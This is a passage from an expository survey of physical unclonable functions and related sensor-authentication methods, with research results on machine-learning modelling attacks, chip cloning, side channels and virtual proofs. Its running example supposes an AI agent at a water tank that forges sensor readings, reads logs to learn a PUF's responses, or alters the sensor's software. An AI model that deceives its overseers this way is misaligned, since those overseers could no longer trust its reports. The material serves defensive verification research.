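| 01 | −3 + 4 = 1 | 1 |
| 10 | −5 + 1 = −4 | 0 |
| 11 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 1 |

The leads for 00 and 01 add up to 5, and so do the leads for 10 and 11. The two sums are equal whatever the delays are, because the first switch cancels out of both. Someone who has seen the responses to 00, 01 and 10 can therefore work out the response to 11 without measuring anything. The leads for 00 and 01 are both positive, so each sum must be positive. The lead for 10 is negative, so the lead for 11 must be positive.

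For *k* switches, the final lead is

Δ = *w*₁Φ₁ + *w*₂Φ₂ + … + *w*ₖΦₖ + *w*ₖ₊₁.

Each *w* is a fixed combination of delays in the chip. Each Φ is −1 if the signals swap an odd number of times from that switch to the end, and +1 otherwise, so anyone who knows the challenge can calculate it. A chip with 64 switches has 2^64 possible challenges but only 65 unknown numbers, the *w*s. Each response shows whether the sum of the *w*s, each multiplied by its Φ, is positive or negative. Given enough challenges and responses, standard machine learning can estimate the *w*s.

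### Learning to answer for the chip

Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, measured how many examples an attacker needs to learn to predict a PUF's responses. They assumed the attacker had collected challenges and their responses, either by eavesdropping on the device and verifier or by briefly holding the device. They also attacked designs meant to be harder to learn. An XOR arbiter PUF sends the same challenge to several arbiter circuits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them output 1. In a feed-forward design, the result of the race between signals partway through the circuit sets one of the later switches.

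| Simulated design with 64-bit challenges | Responses the attacker had | New responses predicted correctly | Computing time on one processor core |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arbiter | 640 | 95% | 0.01 seconds |
| One arbiter | 18,050 | 99.9% | 0.6 seconds |
| XOR of four arbiters | 12,000 | 99% | 3.7 minutes |
| XOR of five arbiters | 80,000 | 99% | 2.1 hours |
| XOR of six arbiters | 200,000 | 99% | 31 hours |
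| Feed-forward with ten loops | 50,000 | 97.9% in the best of 40 attempts | 47 minutes per attempt |

A forgery that predicts 95 per cent of a chip's responses correctly can pass for the chip, because a real 64-stage arbiter PUF repeats only about 95 per cent of its own responses after a temperature change of 45 °C. A verifier lenient enough to accept the real chip after such a change would have to accept the forgery too.

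All these responses came from simulated circuits. The attacks still worked when the researchers randomly flipped some training responses to imitate noise, though attacks on XOR designs needed three to four times as many examples. A follow-up from the same group, Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues' *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*, includes measurements from real chips.

Hashing the responses on the chip before sending them did work as a defence under these assumptions, because it leaves an eavesdropper nothing to learn from. However, the chip must correct every error in a response before hashing it, which makes the chip more expensive, and an attacker who can probe the chip's internal signals can read the responses before they are hashed.

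Researchers also hoped that adding arbiters would make the attack too slow. Noise limits how many can be added, because one unstable arbiter can change the combined output. Many still believed that a large enough XOR design was safe.

*The Gap Between Promise and Reality* (Becker, 2015) describes an attack on a commercial radio tag with a physical unclonable function (PUF). The tag cost a few cents in bulk, and its sellers promoted such tags for detecting counterfeit medicines and luxury goods, and for payment and access control. Each check read 256 response bits from the tag. After four checks, which took less than 200 milliseconds, Becker could impersonate the tag with a device that cost under 25 dollars. He had bought the tags and learned their design from the vendor's test software.

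Becker's other result concerned XOR designs in general. If repeating a challenge gives different responses, the race inside was probably close, so the noise carries information about the delays. An attacker who can repeat challenges and use this information needs an amount of data that grows only in proportion to the number of arbiters, while earlier attacks needed exponentially more. Becker concluded that plain XOR designs of any size were unusable in practice. He also noted that designers often tested their PUFs against fewer than a million responses, although someone with one of these tags could realistically collect billions.

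A natural response was to remove the noise. Wisiol, Graebnitz and colleagues proved that if each arbiter repeats its race and takes a majority vote, a designer can combine as many arbiters as desired and still get stable responses. No attack they knew of could model the result in a reasonable time. *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs without reliability information* (2023) then described an efficient attack on a perfectly stable XOR arbiter PUF, in simulation and on a programmable chip. The attacker must be able to choose the challenges, which an eavesdropper cannot do.

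An agent at the water tank may well be able to read the network traffic or a log of past checks, which would give it the same data as the attacker of 2010 without any equipment. A verifier can prevent this by keeping old challenges and responses from the agent, but only if the agent cannot query the PUF through the sensor's own software.

### Designs said to resist learning

Other designs were also broken within a few years. Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* that the Interpose PUF was proposed in 2018 and broken in 2020. A mixed feed-forward design, proposed in 2020, was broken in 2024. Larger designs still take more responses to attack. In the comparisons they collected, reaching 90 per cent accuracy took about 2,000 responses for one arbiter. For an XOR of seven arbiters, it took 2.4 million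 in one study and 20 million in another.

They propose to measure a design's weakness before anyone has built an attack. In their test, the attacker sees *N* challenges with their responses, then has to predict the response to a new random challenge. The attacker's advantage is

|Pr(correct prediction) − ½|,

which is 0 for pure guessing. They estimate it by simulating a million or more devices of one design, grouping those that gave identical responses to the *N* challenges, and checking how far the devices in each group agree on new ones.

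The Configurable Tristate PUF, which switches between several kinds of circuit depending on the challenge, had no published successful attack. Fei and colleagues found that even one observed response makes its others slightly predictable, and they conclude that it is not secure. That conclusion goes further than the result, because a small bias suggests a weakness but isn't a working attack. Their method also works best with few observed responses. Twenty yes-or-no responses already allow more than a million combinations, so few simulated devices will match all twenty, and real attacks use thousands of responses or more.

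Newer designs do not use an arbiter. The survey by Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi (2026), *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity*, lists a 2025 nanowire PUF by Cao and colleagues, whose responses the tested AI attacks predicted less than 62 per cent of the time, and a 2026 optical chip by Chang and colleagues, with strong reported resistance to modelling. According to Fei and colleagues, the accuracy of attacks on arbiter-type PUFs tends to stay at 50 to 60 per cent until they succeed, then jump above 90. If nanowire PUFs behave similarly, a score near 60 means that the tested attacks failed, but gives little idea of how close a successful one might be.

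The oldest strong PUF is a transparent piece of plastic full of randomly placed glass spheres, which produces a different light pattern for every angle of illumination. Rührmair, Devadas and Koushanfar knew of no attack on it when they wrote. But it needs a large, separate measuring apparatus, and two sets of apparatus may measure the same piece of plastic differently, which helps to explain why it has not been used in cheap sensors.

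### A copy of the memory

The modelling attacks do not work on an SRAM PUF, because each cell is nearly independent of its neighbours and the response stays inside the chip. An attacker has to reach the cells themselves. In *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions* (2013), Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues did this with physical access to the chip and laboratory equipment that can edit circuits, altering a second chip so that it gave the same response as the first. They demonstrated this once, on their own proof-of-concept PUF, which shows that copying is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would succeed on a commercial chip.

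In a later paper, *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions*, the same researchers consider why the chip gave no sign of the intrusion. They write that tamper evidence, the property that an attack should change the response, is "generally assumed and seldom verified". Manufacturers want a PUF that keeps working through heat, cold and voltage changes, and this stability also lets it survive an attack. An intruder can remove up to 99 per cent of the chip's thickness without changing the start-up pattern.

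A coating PUF might do better here. It derives its key from the electrical properties of a protective layer on top of the chip that is full of random particles, so cutting through the layer should change the key. It did well in early tests against some physical attacks.

### What "unclonable" has meant

In theoretical work, "unclonable" is a requirement that a design may or may not meet. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, uses a typical version, in which it must be hard to construct any other procedure, whether a software model or a physical copy, that gives nearly the same responses to every challenge. Wisiol and colleagues proved that their design is stable, but they did not prove that it meets such a requirement. Their case for its security rested on the attacks known at the time.

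Laboratory tests usually measure properties that are easier to test than resistance to attack. Designers report how much responses vary within and between devices, run standard randomness tests, and perhaps try a few known attacks. But two chips can differ in half their response bits and still both be easy to model. Fei and colleagues found that good variation and randomness statistics are a poor guide to how well a device resists machine-learning attacks.

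Marketing has used the word "unclonable" most freely. The chip maker NXP announced its SRAM PUF as "anti-cloning technology" in 2013, the same year that Helfmeier and colleagues published their copy of a different SRAM PUF. The system for the cheap radio tags gave every authorised reader the means to calculate a tag's responses in software, so that shops could check tags without an internet connection. Becker points out that any such reader could make a clone, so the system had given up unclonability. In 2026, Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi still described exact physical cloning as infeasible with current technology, which is hard to reconcile with the 2013 copy.

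Bellemare's fairer summary is that nobody has yet shown a strong PUF to be secure, while weak PUFs are already in wide commercial use for generating keys. That use depends less on whether the PUF is unclonable than on how well the rest of the chip protects the key.

### A key inside an ordinary chip

Once the chip has used the helper data to recover the key from a weak PUF, that key is a string of bits in a register, like any other. Rührmair, Devadas and Koushanfar call it a single digital point of failure. Anyone who reads the register has the key, however random the transistors were. Changes in the chip's power use may also leak the key while the chip computes a signature, and a flaw in the signature scheme would weaken a PUF key just as much as a stored one.

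An attacker may not need the key. Helfmeier and colleagues note that a chip has to decrypt its data before it can process it, so an intruder can collect the decrypted data and ignore the PUF. A PUF also does not stop software from signing false data. The Nikon camera that signed another camera's picture would have done the same with a PUF-derived key.

Strong PUFs also leak information through the surrounding chip. In *Efficient Power and Timing Side Channels for Physical Unclonable Functions*, Rührmair, Xu and colleagues (2014) used power and timing measurements to attack XOR arbiter PUFs and a related design. Researchers had until then considered these two designs the most secure arbiter PUFs.

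A PUF also needs other hardware to protect a message, because it cannot encrypt or decrypt by itself (*Exploring Delay-Based PUFs for Energy-Efficient Low-Overhead Security of Wearable Devices*, 2026). One common alternative is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip that stores keys and keeps a tamper-resistant record of which software the device has started. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi compare both with other trust anchors, the components that the rest of a device's security depends on.

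| Trust anchor | Where the key is | Fit for small connected devices | Protection of an AI model on the device | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | Protected permanent memory | Limited | Strong | Cost, power use and integration |
| PUF in an ordinary chip | Nowhere until needed | Excellent | Moderate to strong | Sensitive to its environment |
| Oscillator-based PUF in a programmable chip | Nowhere until needed | Good | Strong | Takes up part of the chip |
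| TPM combined with features of the running software | Isolated part of the processor | Good | Strong | Complexity |
| Software alone | Ordinary memory or disk | Poor | Weak | Easy to bypass or alter |

These judgements come from a literature review, not measurements, but they show the trade-off for the tank. A PUF suits a cheap sensor better than a TPM does. However, a verifier can use a TPM to check which software the sensor is running, which matters more if the likely forger is an agent that might change that software. A system can also use both, or allow only approved software to use a key derived from a PUF.

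Sensors already in service are harder to equip with PUFs. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (2026) surveys software PUFs, which use a device's software to obtain responses from its existing components, without changing the hardware. These may be the only practical PUFs for an old level sensor, but a program that has taken over the sensor may be able to read the same components. The field also lacks a common way to evaluate such systems. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to combine PUFs with other protections, includes standardised end-to-end evaluation in its research agenda.

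### What a PUF beside a sensor proves

A PUF beside the sensor proves nothing by itself about what the sensor measured. In the tank's sensor, the PUF would sit in or near the processor, and its response is a function of the challenge and the chip:

*r* = *f*(*c*).

The PUF's response does not depend on the water level *h*. Apart from noise, the same challenge produces the same response whether the tank is full, empty or missing. The response also stays the same if someone replaces the ultrasonic transducer, plays a false echo at it, or edits the water-level reading in the processor's memory.

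Signing the reading with a key from the PUF doesn't change this, because the signature protects the number only after it reaches the processor. The PUF's response can depend on the water only if the PUF is itself the sensor, with the physical quantity entering it along with the challenge.

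## Can the reading itself prove where it came from?

In a few laboratory designs, it can, because the physical unclonable function (PUF) is itself the sensor. A correct response is then evidence about the measured quantity as well as the device. If *c* is the challenge and *q* the quantity, the response is

*r* = *f*(*c*, *q*).

Researchers have built or proposed such designs for temperature, voltage, small distances, neutrons and the arrangement of a closed room, but none of them measures water level.

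### Proving a temperature from a distance

Rührmair (2014), in *Virtual Proofs of Reality*, asked how someone could prove a physical fact to a distant party over an ordinary data link. The usual answer is a sealed sensor that holds a secret key and authenticates its own measurements. Rührmair wanted to do without the key or the seal. In a virtual proof, the verifier makes one or more "witness objects", measures them in private, and hands them to the prover, who must convince the verifier. The prover may open, inspect and alter the objects with any existing technology, but should still be unable to prove anything false. At the water tank, the agent would be the prover.

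The temperature proof uses an electronic PUF whose responses change with temperature, which designers normally regard as a defect. Suppose the tank's owner wants to check temperatures from 0 to 40 °C in steps of five degrees. During enrolment, the owner brings the PUF to each of the nine temperatures, applies random challenges and records the responses in a secret list. The owner then installs the PUF at the tank. When the agent claims the temperature is 20 °C, the owner sends it some unused challenges from the 20 °C part of the list and compares the responses with the recorded ones, as with any strong PUF, then deletes the used entries.

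If the owner plans *w* checks with *n* challenges each, at *k* possible temperatures, the list needs *wnk* entries. It must cover every possible temperature because nobody knows in advance which ones will occur. Hourly checks for a year, with 20 challenges each and nine possible temperatures, require about 1.6 million entries.

A successful check shows that this particular PUF was at 20 °C between when the owner sent the challenges and when the responses came back. It therefore confirms which device responded, rules out replay and, unlike a signature, shows that the reading is true. But the reading is of the PUF's own temperature, which is the water's temperature only if the PUF is in the water.

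The proof works only if responses at one temperature don't help anyone predict the responses at another. Rührmair's main candidate was an existing circuit, the Bistable Ring PUF, in which between 5.81 and 9.9 per cent of the responses depend on temperature. Only one or two of 20 randomly chosen challenges would be sensitive to temperature, so the owner has to find the sensitive ones during enrolment and use only those. He also suggested an XOR arbiter PUF with 8 to 16 arbiters, enough for heat to upset its responses. Becker published his attack on XOR designs of any size a year later. Rührmair warned that someone who learns the exact properties of an electronic PUF may be able to calculate its responses at a temperature other than its current one.

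He also described proofs of distance and destruction. In the proof of distance, the prover shines a laser through two pieces of light-scattering material, and the pattern behind them depends on the gap between them. This method can resolve differences of about one wavelength but cannot cover distances of metres. In the proof of destruction, the verifier records the responses of an optical PUF, encloses it in another one, and records the responses of the combined object. The prover first shows that the combined object still exists, then melts or dissolves the outer layer and answers challenges for the inner PUF, which nobody could have measured through that layer. A version with photons instead of solid objects would require the prover to store quantum states until the check.

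The 2014 paper contains no experiments, but *Virtual proofs of reality and their physical implementation* (Rührmair, Martinez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2015) reports proof-of-concept experiments for all the optical and electronic versions.

### When two values give the same response

A PUF can also supply the measurement, instead of confirming a value the prover claims. *PUF Sensor* (2017) tests this with a ring-oscillator PUF, which compares the speeds of small circuit loops that switch back and forth continuously. Manufacturing variation makes one loop slightly faster than another, and a change in voltage or temperature can reverse the order. The design does not need a strong PUF. Its protocol is meant to resist eavesdropping and detect changes to the value in transit. The sensor worked much better when the researchers used only the most sensitive responses.

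Voltage is an attractive quantity to measure this way because so many transducers produce one. *Trustworthy Proofs for Sensor Data using FPGA based Physically Unclonable Functions* (Chatterjee, Sahoo and colleagues, 2018) describes a voltage protocol of this type. The verifier sends a challenge without knowing the voltage at the other end. When the PUF responds, the verifier searches its list for the voltage that gave the same response during enrolment.

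Chatterjee and colleagues object that two voltages may produce the same response. Suppose the list for one challenge contains 1011 at 3.0 volts, 1011 at 3.1 volts and 0010 at 3.2 volts. If the device is at 3.1 volts, a verifier that searches the list in order will stop at 3.0 and record the wrong value, although the PUF is genuine and nobody has interfered. Rührmair's temperature proof has the same weakness, because the verifier chooses the temperature steps without first checking that the PUF behaves differently at each one. Chatterjee and colleagues also point out that searching a long list in order takes time.

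An owner can avoid most wrong matches by testing the PUF during enrolment, discarding challenges that do not separate neighbouring values, and using several challenges per check. Chatterjee and colleagues propose a worse alternative, in which an ordinary sensor measures the temperature and the device appends a code for it to the verifier's challenge before applying the challenge to the PUF. Different temperatures then produce different challenges, so their responses should differ too. But the device can append a code for a false temperature. The PUF would reveal this only if the real temperature also changed the response, and between −20 and 80 °C the reliability of their PUF was 79 to 88 per cent, so a device at the wrong temperature would often give the expected response.

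Chatterjee and colleagues assume that the attacker can read and change messages but does not have the PUF and cannot control the temperature. An agent that runs the sensor's software is in a stronger position than this attacker. The researchers also tried to model the PUF from 200,000 examples. Their model correctly predicted each output bit 76 to 79 per cent of the time, and complete four-bit responses about 39 per cent of the time. They consider that low, but guessing would succeed only about 6 per cent of the time. Because their protocol sends only one challenge per reading, a forger with this model could pass about two checks in five.

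*A PUF-Based Security Framework for Fault and Intrusion Detection* describes an electronic design that puts the PUF at the point of measurement and is meant to detect both gradual and sudden deviations in a sensor's output.

### A neutron sensor made of gel

As with the seismometer, an arms inspector and the host country each fear that the other will misuse the equipment, and electronics make misuse hard to rule out. In *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, Philippe and d'Errico (2020) built a sensor that both sides can examine because it is a small glass vial of gel.

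Each cubic centimetre of the gel contains about 4,000 fluorocarbon droplets, each a tenth of a millimetre across, and up to 70 million much smaller solid spheres that scatter light. The droplets are superheated, meaning they are still liquid above their boiling point. When a fast enough neutron hits a droplet, the droplet can boil into a bubble about six times as wide, which stays there and pushes the neighbouring spheres aside.

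To read the sensor, someone shines a laser into the vial and photographs the pattern of light that comes out. The challenge is the laser's position and angle, and the response is the pattern, which software turns into a string of bits. Moving the beam by 0.025 millimetres or changing its angle by about 0.00001 radians gives an unrelated pattern. Each sensor therefore has about a million usable positions and 25 billion usable angles, or roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁶ challenges. At one challenge per nanosecond, trying them all would take most of a year.

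In an inspection, the object stands between a neutron source and a row of sensors. The source's neutrons are too slow to boil the droplets, but if the object contains uranium-235 or plutonium-239, they cause fission, which releases some neutrons fast enough to do so. Afterwards the inspector and the host shuffle the sensors, so that the host cannot expose dummies while keeping the genuine ones elsewhere. The inspector then sends challenges from a secret list recorded before the visit. If the responses match the recorded ones, the sensors have not changed and no fast neutrons have reached them. The inspector learns only that the object contains no fissile material.

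The host can supply the laser and the camera because the inspector doesn't have to trust either. Rigging the camera wouldn't help a host that doesn't know which responses the inspector recorded. The host could measure the sensor before the exposure and replay the responses it measured afterwards, but it would have to guess the right challenges among 2.5 × 10¹⁶ possibilities. To protect itself, the host can X-ray the sensors and cut open a few that it picks at random.

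A match is strong evidence that the gel is undisturbed, but a mismatch is weaker evidence of neutrons, because rough handling or a badly aligned laser could also cause one. The sensor can also miss a weak source. In the more opaque vials, it took one to nine new bubbles to make a response completely unrelated to the original. On average, about 4,400 neutrons from the laboratory source had to cross a vial to make one bubble, so where nine bubbles were needed, about 40,000 neutrons would cross before the response changed completely, though a partial change might be enough to fail the check.

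Philippe and d'Errico based their case for security on calculation and did not have anyone try to forge a response. Copying a vial would mean placing every sphere correctly, which no known manufacturing technique can do. Simulating the light in one cubic centimetre of gel for a single response would take about 10²⁶ operations, or three years on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ a second. They also wrote that they knew of no successful machine learning attack on an optical PUF, but *Linear and non-linear machine learning attacks on physical unclonable functions* (2023) recounts one on an integrated optical PUF, a more compact type whose parts stay in fixed positions. The attackers predicted its light patterns with very high accuracy. The gel sensor may be much harder to predict because its laser can move, but nobody has tried such an attack on it. Philippe and d'Errico wanted government experts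 to try to defeat it.

### Twenty mirrors in a steel container

Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023), in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, applied the same principle to a whole room. They mainly wanted a way to check from abroad that stored nuclear warheads have not moved, but they also mention artworks, currency and data centres.

They used a steel shipping container six metres long with empty oil drums inside. A transmitting antenna sends radio waves between 3 and 9 gigahertz, which bounce off the walls and the drums before they reach a receiving antenna. Around the antennas stand 20 small aluminium mirrors on motors, each of which can turn to any of 200 positions. A challenge sets all 20 mirrors. The response **a** is the strength of the received signal at 100 frequencies, and the verifier compares it with the enrolled response **b** by computing

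*d*(**a**, **b**) = √[Σ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)²].

The inspector visits once, installs the equipment, records the responses to a secret set of random challenges and has the room sealed. The inspector then sends challenges remotely, perhaps once a minute, and the host must return each response quickly. Most of the challenges can be decoys that aren't in the secret set. The inspector can't check the responses to decoys, but the host can't tell them from real challenges, so it never has a safe interval in which to move something and put it back.

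Over four weeks of measurements, repeated responses to the same challenge differed far less than responses to different challenges. The researchers then moved one drum on a motorised table. A shift of about one millimetre pushed the average response beyond the normal variation, defined as its mean plus three standard deviations. A shift of 7.5 millimetres had as much effect as taking the drum out of the container.

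The 20 mirrors have 200²⁰, or about 10⁴⁶, possible settings, but many of these produce nearly the same response. A mirror has to turn by 44 degrees before the change in response can be reliably distinguished from normal variation. That leaves about eight useful positions per mirror and 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, challenges. Recording them all at 0.4 seconds each would take a host more than ten billion years. Calculating a response from the physics would mean solving for about a trillion unknowns within seconds, a problem a thousand times larger than the largest simulations of the time.

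Machine learning is the serious threat, as it is for electronic PUFs. Tobisch and colleagues assumed a host that uses the room's own equipment to collect challenges and responses, trains a model on them, then removes the room's contents and uses the model to answer challenges. They tested four types of model with 4 to 20 moving mirrors and up to 1.28 million challenge-response pairs. The best was a neural network with eight hidden layers of 3,072 neurons. They counted the system as broken once the network's average error fell within the normal variation of the real room. This criterion favours the attacker, since a host would need a lower error to pass every check for months. With 16 to 20 mirrors and a million pairs, the network failed to break the system.

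It was still improving, however. Its error fell with the number of training pairs *N* roughly as a power law,

error = *a* · *N*⁻ᵇ,

which is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Tobisch and colleagues extended the line to the point where the system would break. For 16 mirrors it reached that point at about 3 million pairs, and for 20 mirrors at about 11 million. Collecting 11 million pairs at 0.4 seconds each takes a little over seven weeks of uninterrupted measurement, which they round to eight.

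Eight weeks is very short for a treaty that runs for years. A host that planned to cheat could leave the warheads alone for two months while it collected its examples, then remove the warheads. Sending more fake challenges would not prevent this, because the host measures the response to every challenge and can add each one to its training data. The four weeks of stable measurements also cover only half the time the attack would need.

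Tobisch and colleagues reply that nothing limits the system to 20 mirrors. They found that the number of pairs an attacker needs grows as a power of the number of mirrors. In their estimates, going from 16 to 20 mirrors multiplied the number of pairs needed by 3.7, which corresponds to a power of about 5.8. If the same power holds, doubling the mirrors to 40 would multiply it by about 56, and the host would have to measure for around eight years. That would be long enough for many agreements, but it is a rough figure, extrapolated from two estimates that are themselves extrapolations.

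The reply also depends on future progress in machine learning. The researchers expect better networks to reduce the data needed only by a constant factor, as in other areas of deep learning, but a factor of ten would still cut eight weeks to less than six days. With a cryptographic key, a designer can offset such gains by adding a few bits, since each bit doubles the attacker's work. Adding mirrors increases security more slowly, and each mirror needs a motor and space in the room.

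### Radio waves inside a computer case

The same physics can protect a single computer. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) placed two antennas inside a metal case and compared the radio signal between them with a reference recorded at a trusted moment. If the difference grows too large, the computer can erase its keys. The system uses no challenges and has no distant verifier, so the owner has to trust the monitoring equipment, which in a finished product would sit inside the case it protects.

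To imitate an intruder tapping a circuit, the researchers used a robot to lower metal needles through holes in the lid. In an empty box, the system reliably detected a needle a tenth of a millimetre thick once it was 16 millimetres inside. Detection was harder in a running server, because its fans and changing temperature also disturb the signal. For ten days, the researchers varied the computing load and repeatedly inserted a one-millimetre needle to a depth of 40 millimetres. They ignored the 30 per cent of frequencies that had fluctuated most during a trial period, and set the threshold so that there were no false alarms. The system then detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. With radio chips that cost less than five dollars each, it detected the needle at 90 to 108 positions.

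Those 117 positions were among 170 holes through which a needle could enter the server. The researchers left out nearly all the other holes because the antennas covered their part of the case poorly. Places close to the walls are also hard to monitor. Staat and colleagues did not test the system against an attacker who knows about these gaps and exploits them, and they recommended that a third party try to defeat a finished version.

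Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) later considered such an attacker in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*. They assume the attacker knows exactly how a needle will change the signal and can transmit a second signal to cancel the change. This would probably work against the original system. Their defence is a circuit board with 64 small reflectors, each of which can switch between two states. Like the mirrors in the shipping container, the board changes the path of the waves, and the attacker does not know its current setting.

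The researchers calculated the attack from real measurements at 250 needle positions instead of transmitting a cancelling signal. An attacker who knew the setting could hide the needle. One who didn't know it and cancelled the average effect over many settings escaped detection less than 10 per cent of the time at the frequencies where the board had most influence, and more often at other frequencies.

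The same board can reduce the disturbance from a fan. The next table gives results for a narrow radio band of 20 megahertz, without a cancelling signal. The original system used 7,000 megahertz, which could conflict with radio regulations.

| Setting of the reflectors | Fan when the threshold was set | Fan during the test | False alarms | Needles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Off | Off | 0% | 23.8% |
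| Random | Off | On | 83.4% | 6.9% |
| Random | On | On | 0% | 77.0% |
| Chosen to suppress the fan | Off | Off | 0% | 24.8% |
| Chosen to suppress the fan | Off | On | 2.4% | 20.0% |
| Chosen to suppress the fan | On | On | 0% | 22.8% |

With a random setting, the fan made the system nearly useless, because it either raised constant false alarms or missed three needles in four. A well-chosen setting removed most of that problem, although the system still missed more than a fifth of the needles. But settings chosen to withstand the fan must also be ones the attacker cannot guess, or they won't protect against the cancelling signal. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues have not yet shown both protections at once. They suggest finding many good settings and choosing among them at random. They also think the board could supply challenges for virtual proofs, if further work shows that the responses are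 hard to predict.

### What the verifier has to prepare and keep secret

Virtual proofs require a lot of work by the verifier before the first check. The owner of a temperature-sensitive PUF has to heat and cool it through every step of the scale. An arms inspector has to make each gel sensor, measure it and keep it in custody until it reaches the site. The radio-monitored room needs only one visit, but someone has to install the mirrors, and the room would have to be enrolled again after any authorised change to its contents.

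The verifier also has to keep its list of challenges and responses secret. A virtual proof removes the secret key from the sensor, but an agent that could read the list could answer every check without the object. Rührmair counts this private information among the drawbacks of his method. It is a smaller problem for an arms inspector, whose list stays in another country, than for a tank owner whose computers the agent may already use.

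Each entry works only once, because the prover has seen the response. For the room, a genuine check every minute for a year would use 525,600 entries, which the inspector could record in about two and a half days. The list must be much longer when the quantity can take many values. If someone found a PUF sensitive to water level, a two-metre tank measured in one-centimetre steps would have 200 levels. A check every minute for a year, with 20 challenges each time, would need 2.1 billion entries, and the owner would have to record them with the water at every level.

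Rührmair sketched a way to avoid the list, which he called a public virtual proof. It requires an object that produces its responses at once, while anyone can calculate them from a published description, but only slowly. The verifier picks a new challenge, checks that the response arrives too quickly to have been calculated, and later calculates it to confirm that it is correct. No secret is necessary, and the prover could make the object. It is difficult to find an object that stays faster than any computer an attacker might use. In 2014 nobody had published one that responds to temperature, and Rührmair presented the idea as a high-risk direction for research.

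The method suits simple quantities. Rührmair thought it might work for pressure, humidity, current and altitude if someone designed suitable PUFs for them. A camera, which an agent's supervisors might prefer to any of these, is much harder. With *p* pixels and *s* brightness levels per pixel, it can record *s*ᵖ different images. Even a 100-pixel black-and-white camera can record more than 10³⁰, far too many to list. Rührmair suggested proving each pixel separately, which reduces the number of cases to *p* × *s*. For a camera with a million pixels and 256 brightness levels, every challenge in every check would still add 256 million entries to the list.

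## How long does a fingerprint stay valid?

A radio's fingerprint can go out of date within minutes of the radio being switched on, while one type of memory chip still reproduced about 97 per cent of its start-up pattern after two years. Most other tests lasted only days or weeks, like the four weeks of measurements in the radio-monitored room, but a level sensor may stay in its tank for many years.

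### What changes a fingerprint

Temperature affects almost every part of a device, including the frequency of its oscillator, the speed of its transistors and the noise in its circuits. A change in supply voltage also speeds up or slows down the transistors. In a physical unclonable function (PUF), this can change which of two signals arrives first if they arrive at nearly the same time. As they age, many transistors need a higher voltage to switch on, so circuits slow down. A repair may replace the part that carried the fingerprint.

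A moved antenna or a new receiver can also change the measured fingerprint while the device stays the same.

Restarts cause a different problem for an SRAM PUF, whose memory cells show their start-up pattern only after a complete loss of power. Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues warn in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (2026) that a system reset on common microcontrollers usually leaves the memory powered. The cells then keep their old contents, so the chip cannot recover its key. A brief dip in the supply voltage can have the same effect.

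### Radios that warm up, move or change channel

*Characterizing and Mitigating the Effects of Device Temperature on RF Fingerprinting Accuracy* (Albousayri and Hamdaoui, 2026) reports tests on 12 Bluetooth devices of one model, each recorded for 20 minutes after being switched on. The devices warmed from about 30 to 56 °C, mostly in the first five minutes. A neural network trained on the first three minutes identified which device sent later signals only about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for guessing. A major cause was the carrier frequency offset, which changed with temperature in much the same way wherever the device was placed.

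Removing the frequency offset before classification raised accuracy to about 90 per cent, although it discards one of a radio's most distinctive traits. Giving the network each device's temperature along with its signal kept accuracy above 97 per cent. When a metal object also blocked the direct path, accuracy was about 92 per cent when including the temperature, 60 per cent with the offset removed and 20 per cent with neither.

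The device measured the temperature with its own thermometer and sent the reading in its message, so the verifier has to rely on a reading from a device it hasn't yet identified. The thermometer can also fail. In *NonSense*, Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026) aged a programmable chip with heat and excess voltage, and took every reading at the same chamber temperature. After 14 hours of stress, the chip's built-in thermometer read 6 °C higher than at the start. By 36 hours it was returning an invalid code equivalent to −273.15 °C. The researchers couldn't tell whether the 6 °C rise came from the thermometer or from extra heat inside the chip.

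A few weeks seem to matter less when conditions stay similar. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *IriSig-Spoof*, recorded 5.17 million messages from 66 Iridium satellites over 32 days. They trained a network on the first seven days and tested it, without retraining, on the other 25. It identified the satellite 90.8 per cent of the time from almost raw signals, and 97.75 per cent after software had standardised each signal's strength, frequency and phase. Combining this standardisation with artificially varied training signals lowered accuracy to 95.1 per cent.

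These results come from one summer month and one receiving station. Each message also contains the satellite's identity number. Guo and colleagues argue that coding scatters this number through the signal, but the network may still have learned something from it.

They also tested whether a threshold for refusing unknown radios would remain valid. When set to refuse 5 per cent of genuine signals from the first four days, it refused about 5.5 per cent on the fifth. This is encouraging but covers only one day. For Wi-Fi devices, *MobRFFI* (2025) found fingerprints stable to within 3 per cent during a day, and cites earlier evidence that they degrade significantly over days or weeks.

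A change of frequency channel can weaken a fingerprint much more than a change of date. *Learning Robust Radio Frequency Fingerprints Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gutiérrez del Arroyo Pérez, 2022) studied WirelessHART, a radio system for industrial sensors that switches between channels. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, classifiers trained on one channel could score above 0.9 on that channel but below 0.05 on another. Training on several channels raised the average score across all channels from 0.657 to 0.957.

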